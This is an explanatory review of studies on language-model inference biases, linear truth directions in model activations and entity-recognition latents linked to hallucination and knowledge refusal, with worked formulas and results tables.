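Under either explanation, the result fits poorly with the idea that recognising a name simply makes a model more likely to answer yes. The frequent names had presumably appeared far more often than the rare ones in the models' training data, yet the models accepted fewer inferences about the frequent names.

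### Word frequency once the names are gone

The researchers combined random premises with generic labels to study frequency without interference from stored facts. To check that the labels had worked, they asked the models about the masked hypotheses alone. GPT-3.5 classed only 2 of the 1,784 hypotheses as true, and LLaMA classed 111 as true.

Removing the names reduced the average rate of false entailments across the three models from 31.3 to 16.6 percent, which is some of the clearest evidence in the study that names contribute to the errors. Both conditions used random premises and the same hypothesis predicates, so neither the logic of the items nor the wording of the predicates can explain the drop.

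The models still wrongly answered yes to about one item in six, and these errors varied with word frequency. In the published paper, the models were 1.6 (LLaMA), 1.8 (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 (PaLM) times as likely to accept an invalid inference when the hypothesis's predicate was more frequent than the premise's. The early draft gives the underlying percentages and slightly lower ratios for LLaMA (1.5) and GPT-3.5 (1.7).

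| False entailments in the draft | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic labels, hypothesis more frequent | 26.9% | 23.8% | 11.5% |
| Generic labels, hypothesis less frequent | 18.0% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Original names, hypothesis more frequent | 32.2% | 40.8% | 31.4% |
| Original names, hypothesis less frequent | 28.4% | 29.6% | 24.9% |

With the original names in place, the ratios are only 1.1 to 1.4. McKenna and colleagues take this to mean that models use memory when they can and fall back on frequency when they can't. The differences in percentage points support this less clearly. Frequency makes a difference of 11.2 points with names and 9.8 without them for GPT-3.5, and 6.5 and 5.7 for PaLM. Only LLaMA shows a larger difference without names. The ratios for GPT-3.5 and PaLM rise mainly because removing the names makes errors rarer overall, so frequency might have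 much the same effect with or without names.

Counts from scanned books are also only a rough guide to the models' training data, which included a great deal of web text. Requiring a fivefold difference makes small errors in the counts matter less. Random errors would tend to weaken a real association, and they are unlikely to produce the same one in three models. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, later used word counts from a different source and found a similar pattern in newer models, so the association probably does not depend on Google's books.

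It is less certain that frequency itself influences the models. Cheng and colleagues compared verbs in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found that general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs below them. "Talk", for example, is more general than "whisper", and whispering to someone entails talking to them. A model that had learned to infer general conclusions from specific premises would tend to make the same errors as one that had learned to favor common words.

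The random premises don't separate these two habits, because the more frequent predicate is usually also more general. They also don't show that the relative frequency of the two predicates matters. A very common predicate in the hypothesis will be more frequent than the predicates in most randomly chosen premises, so a model that used only the hypothesis could produce a similar result. Testing this would require items that keep the hypothesis fixed and vary only the frequency of the premise's predicate.

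### How much performance depends on the biases

The researchers also divided the original items by whether attestation pointed to the correct answer. It did when the hypothesis was attested and followed from its premise, or was unattested and did not follow. In the other items, the hypothesis was attested but did not follow, or was unattested but did follow, so attestation pointed to the wrong answer.

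For this comparison they used the model's confidence as well as its answer. An item scored 0.5 + 0.5p if the model chose "entailment" with probability p, and 0.5 − 0.5p if it chose "neutral" or "contradiction" with probability p. Accepting only items above a cut-off score gives one value of precision and one of recall, and varying the cut-off traces a curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is larger when a model gives valid inferences higher scores than invalid ones.

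A random classifier's area equals the share of valid items, ξ, which differs between subsets. The researchers therefore used a normalised version from Li and colleagues:

AUC_norm = (AUC_ξ − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

AUC_ξ is the area measured with ξ as the lower limit on precision. Half of the development items were valid, so ξ was 0.5. GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 74.6 percent on these items, which gives a normalised score of (0.746 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 49.2 percent, about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

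| Normalised AUC | Original names, agrees with attestation | Original names, opposes it | Generic labels, agrees | Generic labels, opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 appears to judge inference very well on items that agree with attestation, but it does barely better than chance on items that oppose it. A model that relied on attestation alone would do worse than chance on the opposing items, so the premise must have had some influence on GPT-3.5's answers. A single score for all the items would hide this contrast.

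Generic labels improved every model's score on the opposing items but lowered scores on the agreeing ones. PaLM gained 15 points on the opposing items and lost 21 on the agreeing ones. Hiding the names is therefore only a partial remedy, and a user who wants to know about India can't always replace the name with "location X".

Dividing the items by frequency produced smaller gaps. In the draft, the models scored 7 to 12 points lower on items that opposed the frequency rule than on items that followed it with the names in place, and 13 to 16 points lower with generic labels. The gap widened in all three models, which supports the idea of a fallback better than the error rates do.

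GPT-3.5's 74-point gap for attestation might partly reflect its own quirks. If certain phrasings made the model answer both "true" and "entailment", grouping items by its own true/false answers would also group them by that quirk. To check this, McKenna and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a hypothesis as true if at least two of the three models labelled it true. GPT-3.5 then scored 70.8 on agreeing items and 23.5 on opposing ones, a gap of 47 points. The gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly, to 59 and 52. Model-specific quirks may explain a good part of GPT-3.5's original gap, but a large gap remains without them.

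With this shared vote and generic labels, the models still scored 19 to 25 points lower on the opposing items. Stored facts about named entities probably don't fully explain this gap, since "location X exports food Y" doesn't identify any particular fact about India. Something in the predicates must also connect judgments of truth with judgments of entailment. A broad predicate could do this, because it makes a statement more likely to be true and may also make a model more likely to accept it.

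Normalised AUC also helps explain the effect of frequent names, because it measures how well a model ranks the items regardless of how often it answers yes. On the development items, GPT-3.5 scored 49.2 with the original names, 43.4 with rare ones and 34.2 with frequent ones. PaLM scored 60.9, 43.6 and 35.3 respectively. Both models became worse at distinguishing valid from invalid inferences, so their lower recall was not only due to answering yes less often. LLaMA's score hardly changed with rare names (30.0 and 31.8) but fell to 26.3 with frequent ones.

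The published paper also tested models on RTE-1, an older inference dataset, where the pattern was weaker. PaLM's development score fell only from 84.5 to 78.3 with frequent names, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher with frequent names (66.0) than with rare ones (63.6). The size of the effect evidently depends on the kind of item.

### GPT-4 and an instruction to ignore the facts

An appendix contains a small test of GPT-4, then a new model. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate AUC, so the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 100. They gave GPT-4 no solved examples and used the majority vote of the other three models instead of asking GPT-4 for its own beliefs.

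GPT-4 scored 85.1 on items that agreed with attestation and 67.6 on those that opposed it. A classifier that always answers yes would score 70.3 and 62.0, so GPT-4's advantage over it shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6. For frequency, the advantage fell from 7.9 points to 3.0. This suggests a stronger model had similar weaknesses, but the borrowed beliefs and the lack of solved examples make a direct comparison with the other models unreliable.

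The researchers also added a line to GPT-3.5's prompt that described the statements as hypothetical and included the instruction "Ignore the veracity of these statements." With random premises, the rate of false entailments fell from 41.3 to 39.0 percent for attested hypotheses and from 18.8 to 17.6 percent for the others. The model answered yes slightly less often overall, but its answers depended on attestation as much as before, with the ratio between the two rates still at 2.2. Replacing the names also still reduced recall sharply, from 90.8 percent to 68.4 percent with rare names and 58.1 percent with frequent ones.

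Students in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues also kept following their beliefs after firmer instructions. The GPT-3.5 result makes it harder to argue that the model merely misunderstood which facts it could use. But the result comes from one wording tested on one model, and OpenAI trained that model's successors much more thoroughly to follow instructions.

### Attested, believed or true

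McKenna and colleagues describe attestation bias as an effect of memorisation, in which a model affirms a hypothesis because the statement appeared in its training data. But they measured whether the model classed the hypothesis as true. Their early draft called the effect a "veracity prior", which describes the measurement better than the published name does.

A model can believe a claim that is not attested in its training text, or disbelieve one that is. A model that has learned that George Bush was the Governor of Texas can work out that he is a politician from Texas without having read it. The claim that the sun rises in the west must occur in many texts as an example of something false, and the researchers label it false in their own prompt.

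Many of the dataset's statements may resemble printed text. In the supplement *Evaluating Relation Inference via Question Answering*, Levy and Dagan report that they extracted more than 63 million different assertions from a Google collection of word sequences. One of these, that chocolate is made from the cocoa bean, occurred 22 times. A model could therefore plausibly have been trained on similar sentences, but this doesn't establish that any particular sentence was in the training data of LLaMA, GPT-3.5 or PaLM, or that the model retained it.

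The researchers considered using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, but it was not available for the GPT-3 series. It would have given a rough measure of how familiar a sentence's wording was, to compare with the models' judgments of truth, although a sentence's probability reflects more than prior exposure.

The experiments cannot show whether truth or familiar wording matters more, because none of them separates the two. A test that did so would use true statements that rarely appear in text and false statements that are often repeated.

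The evidence for an effect of belief is much stronger. Models accepted unsupported hypotheses more often when they classified those hypotheses as true, and removing the names that gave access to stored facts cut these errors by nearly half. Neither result requires the model to have memorized a sentence word for word.

McKenna and colleagues also trace both biases to pretraining, because LLaMA and PaLM showed them after pretraining alone, without instruction tuning or human feedback. GPT-3.5 had received this later training and still showed both biases. But no experiment varied the pretraining text, so the explanation that models acquire these biases by learning to predict human writing remains an inference from three models with broadly similar training.

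It makes little difference to the employee who asks about a company's rulebook whether a wrong answer comes from a remembered sentence in another company's rules or from a belief that most companies have such a rule. The distinction matters more to someone trying to correct the error, because removing memorised sentences from the training data would not help much if the model could still work out or guess the same claim. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) attempt to train a model to follow a premise even when its conclusion is false, which could help with either source of error.

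## 2023 to 2026: Whether judgments of truth follow truth or familiar wording

McKenna and colleagues could not tell whether models accepted a hypothesis because it was true or because its wording was familiar. A simpler test drops the premise and asks a model whether individual statements are true, using true statements with unfamiliar wording and false statements with familiar wording. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, which may differ between true and false statements even when the model's answer is wrong.

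### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in LLaMA-2's activations that separates true statements from false ones. To find out where in the network to look, they gave the model two labelled examples and then the claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the claim true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. A copied activation that moves the answer towards TRUE carries information that the model uses. Activations at the city's name had this effect, and so did activations at the statement's last word and full stop. The model has processed the whole claim by the time it reaches those last positions, so the activations there may represent whether the claim is true.

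The direction itself comes from a subtraction. Marks and Tegmark averaged the end-of-statement activations for true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

To score a new statement, they multiply its activation x by θ, number by number, and add up the products. The logistic function σ then converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

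Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, averaging (4, 1) for true statements and (1, 3) for false ones. The direction is the first average minus the second, (3, −2). The method subtracts the overall mean, here (2.5, 2), from each activation, so a statement at (3, 2) becomes (0.5, 0). The sum is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to 0.82.

This subtraction captures any difference between the two groups, including how closely a city and a country are associated. Negated statements help separate truth from association, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement but keeps the association. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was roughly the opposite of the direction for negated ones, as would be expected if those layers represent association. In later layers the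 two directions lined up.

Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some probes on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated statements about cities made the probes more accurate on negated statements about Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labelled more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words. The two topics share little vocabulary, so particular words are unlikely to explain this accuracy. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, seemed to rely more on surface features, and its activations for number comparisons clustered by words such as "eighty".

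### Truth and probable text

A direction could also separate true from false statements because true ones are more probable as text. As a control, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 texts that make no factual claim, each ending in either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. They computed a direction from these texts in the same way as the truth direction. If the truth direction represented only probability, the new direction should have classified true and false statements about as well.

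Probes trained on probable and improbable text did well only where truth and probability agree. Truth and log probability are positively correlated for plain statements about cities and Spanish words, but negatively correlated for the negated versions. The probes were accurate on the plain statements about Spanish words but did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those with negative correlations. A truth probe that handles both plain and negated statements must therefore use something besides probability. It also can't depend only on whether the model has seen the statement, because hardly anyone writes that "nariz" does not mean "giraffe".

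The steering experiments gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false translations, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answers moved. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. If P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.5, the effect is 1.3 / 1.6, or 0.81.

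| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from probable text made both models much more likely to call false translations true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it did this slightly better than the direction from cities, but it was much weaker at making the model call true translations false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations may be responsible, but they list the result as unexplained. The result is compatible with a model that answers TRUE partly because a sentence seems probable. They steered the models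 only on plain translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would show which of the two the directions affect.

### Subtracting the effect of wording

Srey and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording by scoring each claim after a factual and a non-factual description. For a claim y, the score is:

E(y) = log P(y | factual) − log P(y | non-factual)

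In an invented example, a true claim with rare words has log probabilities of −14 and −15, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 1. A false claim in common words has −6 and −5.5, which gives a score of −0.5. Ranking by raw probability puts the false claim far above the true one, but ranking by the difference puts the true claim first.

They tested 12 base models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the difference averaged 0.69 across eight languages, compared with 0.64 for raw probability. Separately, the two probabilities in the formula scored only 0.63 and 0.60, so the improvement came from the subtraction, not from mentioning facts in the prompt. But the contrast method did no better than asking the model whether the claim was true and comparing the probabilities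 of "True" and "False", which also averaged 0.69.

Srey and colleagues also derived when subtraction should make the scores better calibrated as probabilities of truth. Suppose that the two log probabilities have errors with the same mean and the same standard deviation s, and that ρ is the correlation between these errors. If the assumed share of true claims is correct, the calibration error is at most

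s√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

The bound shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Rare words should lower both probabilities, so a high correlation is plausible, but Srey and colleagues leave open whether the errors in their models are shared.

A further experiment supports their idea more directly. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to give each Hindi claim the same difference score as its English translation. Its score for separating true from false Hindi claims rose from 0.57 to 0.71. When they instead trained it to match both log probabilities separately, the Hindi score stayed at 0.57, and the same procedure lowered the German score from 0.85 to 0.76. Matching both also forces a translation to be as probable as the original, even though the wording differs. The useful information about truth seems to be mainly in the difference between the two log probabilities.

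The method is weak on popular misconceptions, because a description of factual statements should make a model expect whatever people present as fact, including claims that many people get wrong. The test statements were short facts on six topics and did not cover cases where popular belief differs from the truth.

### Truth or common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their truth direction has the same problem. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from common belief. A direction for "most people would agree" would also separate their true statements from their false ones, even when the statements are negated, because most people would agree that Paris is not in Japan.

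*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 warning that a truth probe may identify any property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as how widely people hold a belief. Schouten and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate a model's own "beliefs" from common ones either.

Their experiments do include statements about which there is no common belief. They told Llama 2 and OLMo models that they were looking at a picture, described it as showing four children playing in some water, and added that the children were wet. They then measured how much the description changed a probe's estimate that the second statement was true:

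premise effect = p(hypothesis after premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

There is no popular belief about the children in a picture the model cannot see, so a probe that tracked only popular belief should not respond to premises about them. The probes generally did respond to relevant premises. When the researchers moved a premise's activations along the probe's direction, the hypothesis's score also changed, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws inferences.

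However, the scores also often changed when Schouten and colleagues replaced premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, which should not affect whether the children are wet. They trained their own probes on this kind of material, so they did not directly test the direction Marks and Tegmark found in statements about cities and numbers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

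A probe with only two labels, true and false, has to place every statement somewhere between them. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested such probes on statements about things a model could not have encountered in training. They wrote more than 6,000 statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and also used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The experiments covered 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

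To treat the two-label probes fairly, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to express uncertainty. They used conformal prediction, which turns a probe's score into a set of possible labels, with cut-offs that should keep the correct label in the set at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they counted the answer as "neither". The probes, including the one from Marks and Tegmark, still often confidently labelled invented statements "true" or "false". The probes' directions must therefore respond to some property of these sentences other than an actual fact about Staakess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suspect accidental correlations in the training data but do not identify them.

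Their alternative uses separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", trained on every token of a statement instead of just the last. It classified the three kinds of statement better than the two-label probes and transferred better to new topics. The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, which they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. A measure of how many dimensions the two directions span averaged 1.93, where a single line would give 1.

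To check whether the model uses these directions, the researchers shifted its activations along them just before the word that would make a statement true or false, for example after "The city of Riga is located in". They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The new "true" direction had an effect of 0.44 standard deviations at the strongest setting. The direction computed with Marks and Tegmark's method, as a difference of averages, had an effect of 0.16.

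The evidence for a third signal is less secure, because all the "neither" statements contain invented names. A probe could recognise these statements by the unfamiliar names without representing that their truth is unknown, so the signal might be closer to entity recognition than to a judgment about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements need further validation, and they suggest using claims about events after a model's training data ends. Such claims can involve famous people and places, but the model doesn't know whether they are true.

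The labels are also debatable. Someone could reasonably call "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" false, because there is no such city. So a model that answers "false" has not clearly made a mistake.

### Familiar fiction and invented places

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* adds a comparison between invented names and famous fictional ones. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a popular cartoon, so the claim was probably in a model's training data, while "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" should be new to the model. The researchers gave the invented names letter pairs about as common as those in real or fictional names, so odd spelling is a less likely explanation for any difference in results.

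The study first asked 21 models whether each of a series of true statements was true, false or neither. It then placed 100 fictional or invented statements before the question and asked again. The retraction rate is the share of statements that a model called true the first time but not the second. The table gives the median across models for two of the three topics.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
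|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter pairs like those in real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter pairs like those in fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements disturbed the models' judgments much more than fictional ones did, though the difference was smaller for medicines, the third topic. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the fictional statements also mention real places such as the Pacific Ocean, which makes them look more like the true statements that follow. A long list of meaningless claims might also make the models more likely to answer "false" or "neither" to whatever comes next, and both answers count as retractions.

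The main comparison concerns the familiarity of the surrounding text, so it does not test whether a model is more likely to call a statement true when the statement itself is familiar. An exploratory analysis of the retracted statements comes closer to testing this. In 15 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". All of the statements were true, so the pattern would fit less stable judgments about truths that seldom appear in text. But the researchers used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to propose themes such as this one, and they did not count how often the concepts occur in any training corpus.

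The same study looked for instability inside the models by retraining a probe with fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8 percent of the true statements, and fewer than 2 percent of those about cities, lost their "true" label. These figures are not comparable with the ones in the table because the retrained probe receives the same activations as before. They reflect how well the activations separate the groups of statements, not whether the model changes its answer.

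### The same fact in two orders

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of equivalent sentences to test whether a model recognises a fact equally well in both orders. For example, "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona" and "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona" use the same words and are true in the same circumstances, but the first begins with the name of a famous footballer.

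They mainly tested OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes training data as well as models. They could therefore count names directly in Dolma, an 11-terabyte text collection associated with the OLMo models. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose four relations that hold in both directions. They called a name frequent if it occurred at least 100,000 times. Names in the rarest group occurred at most 1,000 times.

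The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model answered yes to a question about the fact. In the last two columns, both names are frequent and appear either in the database's order or in reverse.

| Relation | Frequent name first, rare second | Rare name first, frequent second | Both frequent, database order | Both frequent, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
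| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

For marriages, the model recognised 26 percentage points more facts when the frequent name came first. The differences for siblings and twinned towns were smaller but statistically significant, while the difference for borders was not significant. When both names were frequent, order made almost no difference. The effect also reversed for facts that the database lists with the rare name first, so it does not simply reflect the database's preferred order. Smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same tendency, although their training data may differ from Dolma.

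All the facts were true, which makes it hard to tell recognition from a tendency to answer yes. The scoring rule makes this harder, because He and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered correctly for any of them. A model that answers yes more readily to sentences beginning with a famous name would produce the same result even if it had learned the facts equally well in both orders. Asking about false marriages in both orders would show how much this tendency affects the result.

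The researchers suggest that writers usually put the famous person first, so the model has seen more sentences in that order. This would be an effect of familiar wording, but they counted how often each name appears separately, not how often the sentences appear. The order might instead affect which facts the model retrieves as it processes the names. A test of wording alone could keep both names in the same order and vary only how common the phrase between them is, for example by comparing "is married to" with "is the lawful spouse of". Researchers could check the frequencies in a searchable corpus like Dolma.

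### Surprising truths and common misconceptions

None of these designs directly tests models where the truth conflicts with what people tend to believe. TruthfulQA did this for finished models in 2021, and Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed the same conflict through training. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

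In the "Truthy Answer" test, the prompt begins with obvious claims and their correct labels, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The model must then label a less obvious claim, drawn from 287 surprising truths, such as "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper", and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". A model that has learned to label claims by how true they sound will do well on the examples but badly on the test claims.

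Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between checkpoints during training, and Apertus, another family of open models, showed a similar pattern. Wen and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers. On a separate arithmetic test, they report that the larger OLMo model's accuracy fell from 81 percent to 0 and returned to 82 percent within about 40 billion tokens of training, after the model had already processed more than two trillion.

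The swings are unlikely to be ordinary noise. The same models performed steadily on ten standard datasets, and the swings remained when Wen and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answers instead of counting correct ones. A single further training step hardly changed the results. The swings probably come from changes in how a model uses its knowledge to answer, since it seems unlikely to forget many unrelated facts and relearn them soon afterwards. Wen and colleagues propose that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which one prevails. They steered the outcome by selecting training text, but only for the arithmetic test.

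In the truth test, the correct label appears to be "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, so a checkpoint that generally leans towards "True" would do well on the first set and badly on the second, whatever it had learned about truth. Comparing the two curves would help to detect this, because such a leaning pushes them in opposite directions, whereas getting better at telling true from false should raise both. The examples in the prompts may also mislead the model. One prompt labels "Crocodiles are reptiles" as true before asking about frogs, so a model could get the frogs wrong by copying the label of a similar sentence.

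Wen and colleagues chose claims that sound true or false to people, but did not measure how common each claim is in the training text. Because the developers of OLMo 3 and Apertus publish their training data, researchers could count how often the misconceptions and their corrections occur, then check whether the models fail mainly on falsehoods that are common in the data or equally on those that are rare but sound plausible.

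## 2024 to 2025: Entity recognition as an explanation of hallucination

In the experiments on inference and truth, a model judges a complete statement. People more often ask a chatbot for a fact, such as where a basketball player was born, and the model must answer or decline. Between late 2024 and early 2025, two research teams traced this choice to internal signals that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a person, place or work. They attribute some hallucinations to failures of these signals.

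Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, even about people the model knows nothing about, which is enough to explain why a model invents a birthplace. This training doesn't explain how a chatbot declines to answer, or why it doesn't always do so. One possibility is that the model has an internal signal for unknown entities, and later training connects that signal to refusal. A hallucination would then occur when the signal is wrong or too weak. Researchers can test this directly by changing the signal, which should turn refusals into invented answers and correct answers into refusals. If this account is right, athletes, cities and songs should also share one signal, since the reason for declining is the same for all of them.

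### Finding the signal in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

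This definition measures what a model can recall, not how often the name appeared in its training data. Some lucky guesses also satisfy it. A model can often guess a city's country from the city's name, and it had six attributes to guess for a film (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, running time and cast), compared with three for a player. Ferrando and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong, since they needed only a reasonable separation between the two groups.

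They then read the model's activation at the last token of each name and decomposed it with published sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by the activity a of its latent, plus a constant b:

x ≈ b + a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + …

For each latent, the researchers calculated the share of known entities on which its activity was above zero, f(known), and the share of unknown ones, f(unknown). The separation score for detecting unknown entities is the difference:

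s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

A latent that is active on 70 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for detecting unknown entities. Its score for detecting known entities reverses the subtraction, giving −0.6.

A high score on players might only reflect something about basketball, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top one. A hypothetical latent that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile. This left one main latent for known entities and one for unknown entities in each model. The best latents were in the middle layers, and in the smaller Gemma model the scores stopped rising at around layer 9.

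The smaller model's two latents were active on these examples:

| Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| the player LeBron James | the player Wilson Brown |
| the city of San Francisco | the city of Anthon |
| the movie 12 Angry Men | the movie 20 Angry Men |
| The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" | The Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" |

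### A known thing or a familiar phrase

"12 Angry Men" is both a film the model can recall facts about and a phrase that appears often in its training data. "20 Angry Men" is neither, so the signal may respond to familiar phrases as well as to known entities. The misspelled "Michael Joordan" raises the same doubt, because a human reader would probably guess which player was meant despite the unfamiliar spelling.

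Ferrando and colleagues tested a related objection, that the latents merely reflect how predictable a token is. After "12 Angry", the word "Men" is almost certain, whereas the last part of an obscure name is hard to guess. In a large sample of web text, they found correlations of about 0 to 0.067 between the latents' activity and the probability of each token across three models, and concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

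That conclusion is weaker than the small correlations suggest, because a latent that is nearly always off cannot correlate strongly with something that varies over every token. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share p of tokens, the correlation is

r = D·√(p(1 − p))

where D is the difference in average token probability between the tokens where it is on and those where it is off, in standard deviations. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity latent was active on 0.6 percent of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. Treated as on or off, that gives a D of almost 0.9, a large difference. Tokens that activate this latent seem to be much more predictable than average, as the objection would lead one to expect. The unknown-entity latent in the same model had a correlation of zero to three decimal places, which is better evidence against the objection, although Ferrando and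 colleagues note that tokens activating such latents tend to be somewhat less probable.

The latents can't respond to every familiar phrase, or they would be active far more often. It is harder to rule out that they respond to familiar names. One test would be to describe "12 Angry Men" without its title, as an old courtroom drama about a jury that nearly convicts a boy, and see whether the known-entity latent still activates. Another would be to compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

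The researchers tested the names of 283 songs released after August 2024, which should have been new to the models. If the signal were perfect, the known-entity latent would activate on none of them and the unknown-entity latent would activate on all of them.

| Share of new songs that activated the latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
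| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

All three models showed the expected difference, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity latent stayed inactive on nearly half of the songs. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. Songwriters often reuse common phrases and older titles, and if that explains the inactive cases, familiar wording can keep the latent inactive even when the song is new.

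### Turning answers into refusals and back

The autoencoders were trained on Gemma's base model, but the researchers tested the latents in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it used stock phrases that indicate knowledge refusal, such as saying that it lacks access to the information.

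To steer the model, they added a multiple of a latent's direction to its activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

x(new) = x + α·d

The strength α was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about players, films, songs or cities. It declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it had answered correctly without steering. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the unsteered model declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, while the steered model described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

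An intervention this strong can also damage the model's output. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, the unsteered model answered that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400 the model declined to answer, as expected. At 500, still within the chosen range, it replied that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player, and by 700 its answers had begun to break down.

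Removing the unknown-entity direction avoids the need for such a large push. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the model's running activations so that none could write along this direction. For a direction d of length 1, each row w of a matrix becomes

w(new) = w − (w · d)·d

For example, if d were (1, 0), the row (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Refusals then fell sharply, so the chat model must normally use this direction, or something that depends on it, when it refuses.

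The results were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities. Steering with its unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing that latent's direction lowered them, but adding the known-entity direction didn't reduce them.

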